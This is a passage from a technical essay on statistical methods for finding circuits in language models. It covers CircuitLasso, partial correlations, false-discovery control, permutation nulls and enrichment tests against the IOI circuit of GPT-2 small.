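*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, the closest published method for language models. It replaces correlations with regressions that predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. Each coefficient describes an earlier component's relation to the later one with the other earlier components held fixed. In the example, regressing C on B alone gives a coefficient of 0.64. B's coefficient drops to 0 only when A is also a predictor, and A's coefficient is then 0.8.

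Their main demonstration used GPT-2 small and 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection that linguists have labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. Yin and colleagues took the output of each of the twelve layers, converted it into 32,768 sparse features, and averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence. If $Z_i$ is the resulting table for layer $i$, with a row for each feature and a column for each sentence, they chose the coefficients $A_i$ to minimise

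$$\lVert Z_{i+1} - A_i^{\top} Z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert A_i \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Without the penalty the problem has no unique solution, because each feature has 32,768 possible predictors and only 8,551 sentences to fit them on. A nonzero coefficient is a directed edge from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next. To get a circuit for a task, they also regressed the acceptability label on the features of the last layer. They picked the features with large coefficients and traced them back through the strongest edges, one layer at a time.

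The label comes from linguists, so the last step finds features that predict acceptability, whether or not GPT-2 uses them. The features don't predict acceptability very well. With the chosen penalty, the regression classified 72.8% of test sentences correctly, and it still classified 69.1% correctly when the penalty was strong enough to remove almost all of the coefficients.

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with patching on InterpBench, a collection of transformers with known circuits. Here they regressed each activation on those from all earlier recorded locations, not just the previous one. They tested two patching methods: edge attribution patching (EAP), which is the gradient shortcut described in the first section, and a more accurate variant called EAP-ig. Both missing and extra edges count as errors. Over 16 synthetic circuits and one for IOI, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors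 in 16 seconds, EAP-ig 2.98 in 49 seconds, and EAP 3.61 in 34 seconds.

Yin and colleagues describe this as equal accuracy at a lower cost, but the results for the 16 synthetic circuits are less favourable:

| Method | Errors per circuit | Share of proposed edges that are real | Share of real edges found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | 71% | 40% |
| EAP-ig | 2.19 | 85% | 49% |
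| EAP | 3.08 | 51% | 30% |

The shares are averages over circuits. CircuitLasso found none of the real edges in four of the 16 circuits, and EAP-ig found none in one circuit. The 16 circuits have only 53 edges in total, so a method that proposed no edges would average 3.31 errors per circuit. On this evidence, regression on recorded activations does better than EAP and somewhat worse than EAP-ig.

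CircuitLasso does not compare task data with control data. For InterpBench, Yin and colleagues pooled the clean prompts with the corrupted ones that patching requires and fitted a single regression to both. Any component that switches on for the clean prompts will therefore help predict every later component that does the same, as with pooled correlations. The CoLA analysis has no control set. Yin and colleagues did not try fitting the regression separately to task and control prompts and subtracting the coefficients, which would be the regression version of a correlation difference.

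They acknowledge that some of the edges they found are spurious. For example, a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 has an edge to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They attribute this edge to sentences that contain both kinds of word, such as "He said that himself was hungry". If the hunger feature is active only at "hungry", the edge cannot be real in that sentence, because GPT-2's attention heads read only from the current token and earlier ones, and "himself" comes before "hungry". Averaging over tokens discarded the position information needed to rule the edge out.

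### What the order of the layers rules out

The architecture determines the direction of each edge, so CircuitLasso does not have to infer it. In GPT-2 small, the order of the layers gives a direction to 9,504 pairs of heads and excludes the 792 pairs within a layer. For instance, if B and C are both in layer 9, the false edge between them can be ruled out without computing a partial correlation.

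Layer order also helps in choosing what to condition on. Suppose heads A and B are unrelated and both feed a later head C, so that $C = A + B + e$, with a variance of 1 for each term. A and B have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation given C is

$$\frac{0 - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}}{1-\tfrac13} = -0.5$$

If we know C, a high value of A makes a low value of B more likely, so conditioning on C creates a false edge between A and B. If C reads from A and B only on the task prompts, the false edge will also look specific to the task. An inverse covariance matrix of all 144 heads can produce these false edges because it conditions every pair of heads on everything downstream. Predicting each head only from heads in earlier layers avoids this error.

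But the order of the layers rules out less than 8% of the pairs. In the other 9,504, the later head can read what the earlier head wrote to the residual stream, so the architecture alone doesn't rule out a direct link. The stream also complicates regressions between consecutive layers, because each layer's output includes the previous layer's. Yin and colleagues found "-self" features linked from layer 8 through to layer 12. Those links would appear even if the layers in between left the information unchanged.

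If the 792 excluded pairs make up about 8% of the selected edges, the same as their share of all pairs, then shared inputs can evidently produce large correlation differences without any link. Heads in the same layer may share more of their input than heads far apart, so this comparison could overstate the problem for the other pairs.

### When activations determine each other

A more basic objection to conditioning is that methods for inferring causes from correlations assume each variable has some randomness of its own. A network's activations vary only with the choice of prompt, since the same prompt always produces the same values. If one conditions on enough activations, the rest can no longer vary, and their partial correlations become zero divided by zero.

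The PC algorithm, a standard method for causal discovery, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge if the pair is independent given some set of the others (*Algebraic Statistics in Practice*, 2019). This works only if the data are faithful to the true graph, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection. Otherwise, the algorithm can delete an edge between two variables that are directly connected.

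*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a simple example of how the algorithm can fail. Suppose A feeds B, B feeds C, and B is an exact function of A. B cannot vary once A is known, so B and C are independent given A, and the algorithm deletes the real edge between them. It also correctly deletes the edge between A and C, because A gives no further information about C once B is known, and this leaves C with no connections.

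*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is not specific to this algorithm. In its example, $Y$ is the average of a list of numbers $X$, and $Z$ is $Y$ plus noise. Once either $X$ or $Y$ is known, the other adds no information about $Z$, yet $Z$ depends on the two together. No causal graph has exactly this pattern of independences. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies the argument to circuits, concluding that no graph of a network's activations can be faithful because every neuron is a function of the layer below.

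Some activations in a transformer are exact linear combinations of others, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. For example, if an experimenter projects the residual stream before an attention layer, the outputs of the layer's twelve heads, and the residual stream after it onto the same direction, the last number is the sum of the other thirteen.

Researchers have adapted causal discovery to systems with some deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several attempts, one of which removes every variable that the others determine. In a language model, that would leave little besides the prompt. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) is more useful for heads. It suggests that exact relations among the numbers inside a vector can break faithfulness even when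 the vectors themselves satisfy it. The 768 numbers in a head's output have such relations because they vary in only 64 dimensions, and treating the output as a single vector avoids this problem. However, earlier activations still determine the whole vector.

Yin and colleagues accept the objection. They use their regressions only to summarize which components predict which others, and do not claim that they are guaranteed to recover the true causal graph. They treat the regression error as the part of the computation that a linear formula misses, not as noise.

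The objection is strongest when one conditions on all the other heads at once. But in the common-driver example, A accounts for 64% of the variance of B, so conditioning on A alone still leaves 36%. If A feeds ten heads, conditioning on A removes all 45 false edges between them, while each real link keeps a partial correlation of 0.62 given any one of the other heads. Testing every pair of heads against every third head takes about 1.5 million partial correlations for each prompt set, all calculated from correlations the experimenter already has.

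Conditioning on only a few heads fails to remove some indirect edges. Suppose four independent heads each correlate at 0.4 with both B and C, as four S-inhibition heads might with two name movers. B and C then correlate at 0.64. Conditioning on one of the four heads lowers this only to 0.57, and reaching zero requires conditioning on all four.

Conditioning on even a single head can hide a direct link if that head nearly determines one of the linked components. In the earlier chain from A to B to C, suppose B and C correlate at 0.8. If A and B also correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation of B and C given A is 0.62. If A and B correlate at 0.99, it is 0.18, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 prompts. The link from B to C is equally strong in both cases, but in the second, conditioning on A leaves only 2% of B's variance. Before deleting an edge, an experimenter should therefore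 check how much variance remains in both components after conditioning.

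## Choosing a threshold and estimating the false edges

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and if we test them all, some will score highly by chance. A cutoff of p = 0.001 (an absolute $z$ above 3.29) would admit about 10 pairs even if no correlation differed between the task and control prompts. The 24,576 sparse features in the failure audit form 302 million pairs, and the same cutoff would admit about 302,000 of them by chance.

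A false edge here is a pair that passes the threshold only because of sampling noise. Two heads that only share an input are not a false edge, because their correlation does change with the task. A threshold that admits no false edges can therefore still admit pairs whose correlations change only because of shared inputs or changing variances.

### From a fixed cutoff to the false discovery rate

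The simplest threshold is a fixed correlation difference, such as 0.4. If the heads are uncorrelated in both prompt sets, about 50 of the 10,296 pairs exceed this threshold by chance with 100 prompts per set, and practically none do with 300. The same threshold can therefore be lenient or strict, depending on the number of prompts and the heads' baseline correlation.

Keeping a fixed number of top edges is worse in one respect, because it returns that many edges whatever the data. On pure noise, the 100 highest-scoring pairs would all have an absolute $z$ above about 2.6, so each would look significant if tested alone.

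The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error by the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so testing each pair at 0.05/10,296 keeps the chance of any false edge at or below 5%. This requires an absolute $z$ above about 4.57. The pair with correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, which scored 3.4 with 100 prompts in each set, fails. With $n$ prompts in each set, its score is

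$$z = 0.490\,\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2}}$$

which reaches 4.57 at $n = 177$. Even then, if 0.6 and 0.2 are the true correlations, the measured ones will fall short about half the time. Passing in 80% of experiments takes nearly 250 prompts in each set. On the other hand, the requirement grows slowly with the number of pairs. For the 302 million pairs of sparse features the threshold is about 6.4, and a pair with these correlations would reach it with about 340 prompts, if the normal approximation held that far out.

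Avoiding even one false edge is more than most experimenters need, since they will test the selected edges by intervention anyway. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of selected edges that are false. Their procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and selects the first $k^*$, where

$$k^* = \max\left\{k : p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}\right\}$$

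and $q$ is the acceptable share. Suppose 100 pairs have p-values below 0.000486, which is 100 × 0.05/10,296. Chance would put about 5 of the 10,296 pairs below that value, and 5 out of 100 is 5%, so the procedure selects all 100. The threshold in this case is an absolute $z$ of 3.49. If only one pair stands out, the threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

| Threshold | False edges if no correlation differs | Prompts per set for correlations of 0.6 and 0.2 |
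| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of 0.4 | about 50 with 100 prompts per set | any number |
| Top 100 pairs | 100 | depends on the other pairs |
| p = 0.001 | about 10 | 94 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | none in at least 95% of experiments | 177 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | usually none | 105 if it selects 100 edges, 177 if it selects one |

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent. Tests of head pairs are not independent, because each head appears in 143 of them. Bodwin and colleagues worried that their p-values might be negatively dependent, so they used a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli. The standard form of this version divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 9.8 for 10,296 pairs. With 100 selected edges, this raises the threshold from 3.49 to 4.06. Bodwin and colleagues print the sum only up to $k$, which is more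 lenient.

When there are many real edges, an uncorrected cutoff can still give a graph with a small share of false ones. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) built graphs of 4,608 sparse features per layer in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Two features were joined by an edge if their PMI was significant at p < 0.001 in a permutation test. About 10,600 of the 10.6 million pairs in a layer would be expected to pass by chance, but between 328,000 and 446,000 passed. If the test was accurate, only about 2% to 3% of those edges are false.

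Kendiukhov linked features in different layers when their PMI was above 3, a fixed cutoff that gave 97.4% to 99.8% of features at least one link. A cutoff that nearly every feature passes can't separate a small circuit from the rest of the network. Neither graph was built by comparing a task with a control.

### Null distributions for a single edge

A p-value is only as good as the null distribution behind it. There are three common ways to obtain one for a correlation difference, and they test different hypotheses:

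| Null distribution | How to obtain it | Hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical | use the standard normal curve for $z$ | the two correlations are equal, given independent prompts and normal activations |
| Shuffled values | within each set, shuffle each head's values across prompts | the two heads are independent in both sets |
| Exchanged labels | pool the prompts and relabel them at random as task or control | the activations have the same joint distribution in both sets |

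Only the first hypothesis is about equal correlations. Shuffling destroys every relation between the heads, so it estimates how much the difference would vary if both correlations were zero. With 100 prompts in each set, the standard deviation of the raw difference is about 0.14. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.6 therefore differ by only 2.1 standard deviations, although their $z$ is 5.4. This makes shuffling much too strict for strongly correlated pairs, unless the experimenter applies the Fisher transformation first.

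Shuffling can also be too lenient, as DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, showed for a single correlation. Two variables can be uncorrelated but still dependent. In that case, the variance of their measured correlation is not $1/n$ but $\tau^2/n$, where

$$\tau^2 = \frac{E\big[(X-\mu_X)^2\,(Y-\mu_Y)^2\big]}{\operatorname{var}(X)\,\operatorname{var}(Y)}$$

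Shuffling makes the variables independent, which sets $\tau^2$ to 1. Suppose two unrelated heads both have a standard deviation of 1 on short prompts and 3 on long ones, and half the prompts are long. The average variance is then (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the average of the squared variances is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so $\tau^2$ is 41/25 = 1.64. If every pair behaved like this, a cutoff chosen by shuffling to admit 10 false edges would admit about 105.

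To fix this, DiCiccio and Romano studentise the correlation, dividing it by an estimate of its standard deviation that is recomputed after every shuffle. The 2024 review *Randomization Inference* reaches the same conclusion. The studentised test is exact when the variables are independent and approximately correct in large samples when they are only uncorrelated.

Exchanging labels keeps each prompt's activations together, so it preserves the relation between the heads. But as Omelka and Pauly (2011) describe in *Testing equality of correlation coefficients in two populations via permutation methods*, the test can go wrong if the two sets differ in any way, even if only their averages differ.

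Relabelled sets mix task and control prompts, and this pooling creates false correlations, such as the 0.86 between two unrelated heads whose averages both shift by five standard deviations. Correlations that strong vary little from sample to sample, so the difference in correlation between two relabelled sets has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. In the real task and control sets, both correlations are near zero, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. About half of all such pairs would therefore pass a cutoff of p = 0.001, even though the heads are unrelated.

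To prevent this, before pooling the prompts, the experimenter subtracts each head's average within each set and divides by its standard deviation in that set. This leaves both correlations unchanged but removes the differences in average and scale. Omelka and Pauly prove that the test is then valid in large samples if the two sets have the same number of prompts, or if the distributions differ only in average and scale.

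With unequal sets, relabelling can get the variance wrong. If one prompt's contribution to the correlation has variance $\sigma_1^2$ in a set of $n_1$ and $\sigma_2^2$ in a set of $n_2$, then

$$\text{true variance} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}, \qquad \text{variance after relabelling} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_2} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_1}$$

For GPT-2's 61 failures and 239 successes, if $\sigma_1^2$ is twice $\sigma_2^2$, a cutoff meant to admit one pair in 1,000 would admit about seven in 1,000. Studentising the difference fixes this too. In simulations with samples of 20 and 10 and a nominal error rate of 5%, Omelka and Pauly's studentised permutation test had error rates between 4.5% and 5.8%. A test that used a normal curve and a variance estimated from the data had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7%. Omelka and Pauly recommend the normal curve for samples above 100, but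 a test that is accurate at the 5% level may not be accurate at Bonferroni's level of five in a million.

Label exchange must also account for any pairing between prompts. Each three-name control can have a twin among the task prompts that differs from it by a single name. *Testing for equal correlation matrices with application to paired gene expression data* (2018) points out that ordinary relabelling is unsuitable for paired data. Suppose two heads are unrelated, and each head's activations on twin prompts correlate at 0.7. The correlation between the heads on task prompts then shares much of its noise with their correlation on controls. The shared noise cancels in the difference, lowering its standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.10. Ordinary relabelling overestimates this standard deviation because it ignores the pairing, so it rejects edges that it should keep. Swapping labels only within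 pairs of twins avoids the problem.

Strict thresholds take many relabellings. The usual permutation p-value adds one to both counts,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{relabellings with a difference at least as large}}{1 + \text{relabellings}}$$

because the original labelling counts as one of the possibilities. According to *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022), leaving it out could produce an invalid p-value of zero. With 10,000 relabellings the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, so no pair could pass Bonferroni. Passing takes at least 205,919. For 144 heads this is affordable, as it requires no further runs of the model.

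An option that needs less computation is to record only the largest absolute $z$ among all pairs in each relabelling and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. If no pair differs, this threshold has about a 5% chance of admitting any edge. A thousand relabellings are enough, and the threshold accounts for the dependence between pairs.

### When almost every pair differs from chance

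A null distribution can be mathematically correct and still be useless for selecting edges, because nearly every pair differs from it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ran into this with the weights of GPT-2 small. (This is Richard Wang, who was not part of the team that traced the IOI circuit.) He measured how well the directions that one head writes to match the directions that a later head reads from. If $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $R$ is the one through which the later head reads, his score is

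$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A later head can use what it reads in three ways: to decide what to look for, to decide which tokens match, or to decide what to copy. That gives 28,512 scores for the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

Wang calculated exactly how the square of this score would vary if the two heads' directions were randomly oriented relative to each other. About 2% of the scores in a randomly initialised model were at least two standard deviations above the average for random orientations, compared with 47% in trained GPT-2. Using this cutoff to choose edges in GPT-2 would therefore have selected nearly half of all candidates.

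He used an empirical null instead, an idea from the statistician Bradley Efron. It assumes that most pairs are unremarkable and estimates the null distribution from the middle of the observed scores. Wang compared each score with others of the same kind and the same distance between layers:

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for normal data. With this estimate of spread, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate edges. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation instead, the strongest scores inflated the estimated spread so much that 61% of these edges were no longer selected. Another robust measure of spread selected 987 edges, 986 of which were among the 1,051.

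These edges are computed from weights rather than activations, so they show which heads could communicate easily, but not which ones do so on a given prompt. The distinction between the two kinds of null also applies to correlation differences, though. As calculated earlier, prompts that come in groups of ten can make $z$ 1.8 times too large. A threshold of 3.29 then admits about 700 false edges instead of 10. To correct this with an empirical null, we would estimate the standard deviation from the middle of the scores, which would give 1.8, and divide the scores by it.

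The empirical null tests whether a pair's change in correlation is unusual compared with other pairs, not whether the pair changed at all. If the controls are random web text and most correlations shift by a similar amount, that shift counts as normal. This probably helps in finding a circuit, because a circuit that contains half of all pairs explains little. The method fails if much of the middle of the distribution consists of changes that matter.

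### Counting how often an edge returns

Another way to estimate the number of false edges is to run the whole selection on shuffled data. This is especially useful for procedures with several steps, where no formula gives the null distribution.

A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 27B did this for the 131,000 sparse features of one layer. On random web text, it used correlations to shortlist possible partners for each feature, controlling the false discovery rate. It then used a sparse regression like CircuitLasso's to predict each feature from its shortlist, and kept an edge only if each feature helped predict the other. The experiment repeated these steps on 30 resamples of the text, each with a matching control in which every feature's values were shuffled separately.

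| Resamples containing the edge | Edges found | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share that is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| at least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| at least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| at least 5 | 15,165 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| all 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all the edges found at least once could be noise, even though the shortlist controlled the false discovery rate, because that control applies to one step of one run and false edges accumulate over 30 runs. Requiring an edge to appear at least twice removes about 99% of the expected false edges.

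Each run produces about 6,600 chance edges among 8.6 billion possible pairs. If these edges were spread evenly over the pairs, only about two would appear in more than one of the 30 runs, but 1,981 did. Chance edges must therefore be concentrated on certain features, perhaps because of how often these features are active. The shuffled controls include this effect, but a calculation based only on the number of pairs would not account for it.

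The experiment used only one shuffled control per resample, so the small expected counts are rough. An observed count of 0 is compatible with a true average of up to about 3, which would make about 1% of the 302 most stable edges false. Shuffling tests only for independence, so this estimate doesn't include edges caused by shared inputs or by the autoencoder splitting one concept into several features, and those edges will return in every resample. Many of the 302 edges connected near-duplicate features. Others formed groups for grammatical patterns, such as possessive pronouns or negations. The experiment had no task and control prompts, so none of these edges is evidence of a circuit for a particular task.

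### Testing groups of edges

So far, each pair has had to pass on its own. If a circuit's edges connect to each other, an experimenter can find weaker edges by testing whole groups. Zalesky and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, the network-based statistic, for brain scans in 2010. It takes four steps, which *Picture free recall performance linked to the brain's structural connectome* sets out for a study of memory. Applied to heads, they would be:

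1. Calculate $z$ for every pair.
2. Keep the pairs above a first threshold.
3. Group these pairs into clusters, so that one can get from any head in a cluster to any other along selected edges. The size of a cluster is its number of edges.
4. Exchange the task and control labels several thousand times, repeat the first three steps each time, and record the size of the largest cluster. The p-value of a real cluster is the share of relabellings whose largest cluster is at least as big.

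Suppose the first threshold admits 10 edges by chance. Any two of them have about a 2.8% chance of sharing a head, so we expect about one of the 45 pairs to do so. Clusters of two or three edges will be common, but a cluster of ten will be very rare. Ten connected edges could therefore be significant together, even if none passes the Bonferroni threshold individually.

However, as *Functional brain rewiring and altered cortical stability in ulcerative colitis* stresses, a significant result applies only to the cluster as a whole, not to any single edge. The method also misses strong edges that are isolated. And it doesn't protect against false edges caused by shared inputs, because a head and all the heads it feeds form a single cluster that includes those false edges.

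Studies choose very different first thresholds. The colitis study used p < 0.0001, while *Disrupted topological organization of structural and functional brain connectomes*, a study of multiple sclerosis, used p = 0.05. With 10,296 pairs of heads, about 1 edge would pass by chance at p < 0.0001 and about 515 at p = 0.05. Randomly placed edges start to merge into one large cluster when their number exceeds about half the number of nodes, which is 72 edges for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. At p = 0.05, chance edges alone would connect nearly every head, and the size of the largest cluster would depend on little more than the total number of edges. To keep the expected number of chance edges below 72, the first threshold should be stricter than about p = 0.007.

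Differential correlation mining, the method with which Bodwin and colleagues found their group of 165 genes, avoids a first threshold for single pairs. For a component $i$ and a set $A$, it calculates the average correlation difference,

$$\hat\Delta(i,A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j\in A}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{task}} - r_{ij}^{\text{control}}\right)$$

The search starts from a set of components with fairly large correlation differences. It tests every component against the set, keeps those that pass the multiple-testing correction, and repeats until the set stops changing. It then removes the variation that the set's members share and looks for another set.

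Averaging the changes in a head's correlations with many other heads reduces noise. If its correlation with each of 25 others rises by 0.2, each rise has a $z$ of only about 1.4 with 100 prompts in each set. The average of the 25 rises would have a $z$ of about 7 if their errors were independent. But the errors are correlated when the 25 heads correlate with each other. If those heads correlate at 0.3 in both sets, the $z$ of the average is only about 2.5.

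Bodwin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 100 samples per condition, in which 100 variables formed a set. It began to find the set reliably when the correlation difference reached about 0.2. They also simulated groups of variables that correlated equally in both conditions. Most of the alternative methods they tried wrongly reported these groups as changes, but theirs rarely did.

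They then compared one person's brain activity at 91,282 locations during language and motor tasks. The first set contained 913 locations on the surface of the brain, including a group at the back of the left hemisphere, near an area associated with language. The 1,000 locations whose average activity rose most were mainly in the right frontal lobe, so the correlations gave different information from the averages.

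The comparison with the motor task also mattered, because the strongest correlations during the language task were not specific to it. The 1,000 locations that correlated most strongly formed a tight group inside the left hemisphere, and they correlated just as visibly during the motor task, probably because scanners blur neighbouring locations together. This result comes from one person and one pair of tasks, and successive scans of the same brain are not the independent samples that the test assumes. The method should work better for a group of attention heads that all carry the same information than for a circuit that forms a long chain, because correlations weaken along a chain.

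### Reporting a range of thresholds

Any single threshold trades missed edges against false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 10,296 pairs are real edges with an average $z$ of 4 and the rest follow the null distribution:

| Threshold | Real edges found | False edges | Share that is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.01 ($z$ = 2.58) | 55 | 102 | 65% |
| p = 0.001 ($z$ = 3.29) | 46 | 10 | 18% |
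| p = 0.0001 ($z$ = 3.89) | 33 | 1 | 3% |
| Bonferroni ($z$ = 4.57) | 17 | 0.05 | 0.3% |

The strictest threshold lets in almost no false edges but misses 43 of the 60 real ones, while the most lenient finds most of the real edges along with twice as many false ones. The threshold also affects the apparent structure of the circuit. A head with ten real edges would keep about three of them at the strictest threshold and might no longer look like a hub, so a circuit with hubs could appear to have none.

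Without a reference circuit to tune the threshold on, an experimenter may be tempted to lower it until a result appears. *Discriminating cognitive status in Parkinson's disease through functional connectomics and machine learning* called the first threshold of the network-based statistic "often arbitrary" and planned to try five other, more lenient thresholds if the first gave no significant result. Each comparison had an error rate of 1.67%, so trying all six thresholds could raise the chance of a false positive to as much as 10%.

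It is better to fix several thresholds in advance and report the results for all of them, along with the number of edges that relabelled data produce at each. For example, if head 8.6 has the most edges at every threshold from p = 0.01 to p = 0.0001, its rank doesn't depend on the cutoff. If it comes first only at p = 0.01, where most of the edges are false, there is little reason to trust that ranking. The results at different thresholds come from the same prompts, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

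## Testing whether the selected edges are enriched for the task

A strict threshold selects edges whose correlations really differ between the task and control prompts, but those differences may have little to do with the task. They could come from the extra name in the controls, or from a few heads that correlate with almost everything. An enrichment test checks whether more of the selected edges are task-related than a null distribution predicts.

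If someone has already found a circuit for the task by other means, a selected edge counts as task-related when both of its heads belong to that circuit. Otherwise, it counts as task-related when its heads are more strongly linked on this task than on other tasks, which the experimenter can check on new prompts.

### Measuring overlap with a reference circuit

The reference circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has 26 heads, which form 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs. That is 3.2% of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, so 200 edges chosen at random would include about 6.3 reference pairs on average. Suppose the 200 selected edges include 20, a number invented for this example. The fold enrichment is the observed number divided by the expected number, which here is 20/6.3 = 3.2.

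The usual significance test for such an overlap is the hypergeometric test. It treats the selected edges as $n$ pairs drawn at random, without replacement, from $N$ pairs of which $K$ are in the reference. The probability of drawing exactly $k$ reference pairs is

$$P(X=k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

With $N$ = 10,296, $K$ = 325 and $n$ = 200, the probability of 20 or more is about 5 in a million.

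Other common measures describe the same result differently:

| Measure | Definition | Invented result | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold enrichment | observed overlap divided by expected overlap | 3.2 | 1 |
| Precision | share of selected edges that are reference pairs | 10% | 3.2% |
| Recall | share of reference pairs that the method selected | 6.2% | 1.9% |

A list of 200 edges can't have a recall above 200/325 = 62%, however good the method is. Average precision avoids this dependence on the length of the list. The experimenter ranks all pairs by score, calculates the precision at the position of each reference pair, and averages the results:

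$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{k}{\text{rank}_k}$$

where $\text{rank}_k$ is the position of the $k$-th reference pair. If there are three reference pairs, at positions 1, 3 and 4, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. A random ranking of all head pairs would score about 0.03.

Chance precision is much higher for single heads (26 of 144, or 18%) than for pairs, so a precision of 10% is three times chance for pairs but below chance for heads. A random ranking of the heads has an average precision of about 0.21.

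In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures to evaluate a method that ranks heads by the gradients of the task's loss, averaged over paraphrases of each prompt. The ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the IOI circuit, both for this method and for a variant of attribution patching. But the new method's average precision was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the attribution patching family, mostly because it ranks induction and duplicate token heads too low.

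Counting all 325 pairs as task-related is generous, because many of these heads have no known link to each other. By their roles in the circuit, the previous token heads feed the induction heads (8 pairs), the duplicate token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads (28), and the S-inhibition heads feed the 13 name movers of all three kinds (52). That makes 88 pairs, of which a random list of 200 edges would contain 1.7 on average. Pairs of name movers make up 78 of the 325, so a method can score higher on the larger set by selecting edges that come from shared inputs. An experimenter should use the 88 pairs to test a claim about connections, but the 325 are enough to test a claim about which heads take part.

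### How hubs and layers imitate enrichment

The hypergeometric test assumes every set of 200 pairs is equally likely. But edges in a correlation graph cluster, because one unusual head can affect all 143 of its pairs.

Suppose the list consists only of edges from two hubs, heads 9.9 and 10.0, which are both in the reference circuit. Each hub has about 100 edges, with partners chosen at random. Of a hub's 143 possible partners, 25 are reference heads, so on average 100 × 25/143 = 17.5 of its edges are reference pairs. Together the hubs contribute about 35 reference pairs, a 5.5-fold enrichment with a hypergeometric p-value of about $10^{-16}$, even though reference heads are no more likely than other heads to be their partners. A head could become a hub if, for example, its output varied much less on the controls than on the task, which would change its correlations with most other heads.

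Strong hubs occur in trained networks. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 4,065 sparse features in one layer of Geneformer, one at a time, and recorded which features in three later layers changed. Each ablated feature affected 343 later features on average, but 72 affected more than 1,000 each, and the largest hub affected 2,138. These edges came from interventions, so hubs aren't just an artifact of correlations.

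Layers cause a similar problem. Layers 9 to 11 contain 36 heads, and 13 of those are in the IOI circuit. Among 200 random pairs from these layers, about 25 will be reference pairs, more than the 20 in the invented result. A method could favour late layers simply because the model's answer strongly affects the activations there.

### Relabelling and rewiring the graph

A better null distribution keeps the features of the graph that could produce an overlap without any task-specific wiring. The simplest way to build one is to keep the edges fixed, randomly shuffle the head labels, count the reference pairs among the edges again, and repeat the shuffle and count a few thousand times.

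In the hub example, relabelling still gives 6.3 reference pairs on average, but the number varies far more than the hypergeometric test assumes. In 67% of relabellings, neither hub gets the name of a reference head, and the overlap is zero or close to it. In 30%, one hub gets such a name, and the overlap is about 17 pairs. In 3.2%, both hubs do, and about half of these relabellings reach 35 pairs. The p-value is therefore about 0.016 instead of $10^{-16}$.

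Exchanging names only within each layer also keeps the number of edges in every layer. A third of the heads in layer 9 and half of those in layer 10 belong to the circuit, so both hubs now get reference names in one relabelling out of six, and the p-value rises to about 0.08. (*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) holds layers fixed in a similar way for an intervention, by drawing 100 random sets of heads from the same layers as the selected ones.)

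An enrichment can remain after accounting for layers. Zhang and colleagues compared twelve tasks and found seven heads that seemed specific to IOI, six of which are in the reference circuit. Seven heads drawn at random from the whole model would include 1.3 reference heads on average, and at least six in about one draw in 8,000. If the random heads come from the same layers as the original seven, the average rises to 1.8, and at least six are reference heads in about one draw in 2,000.

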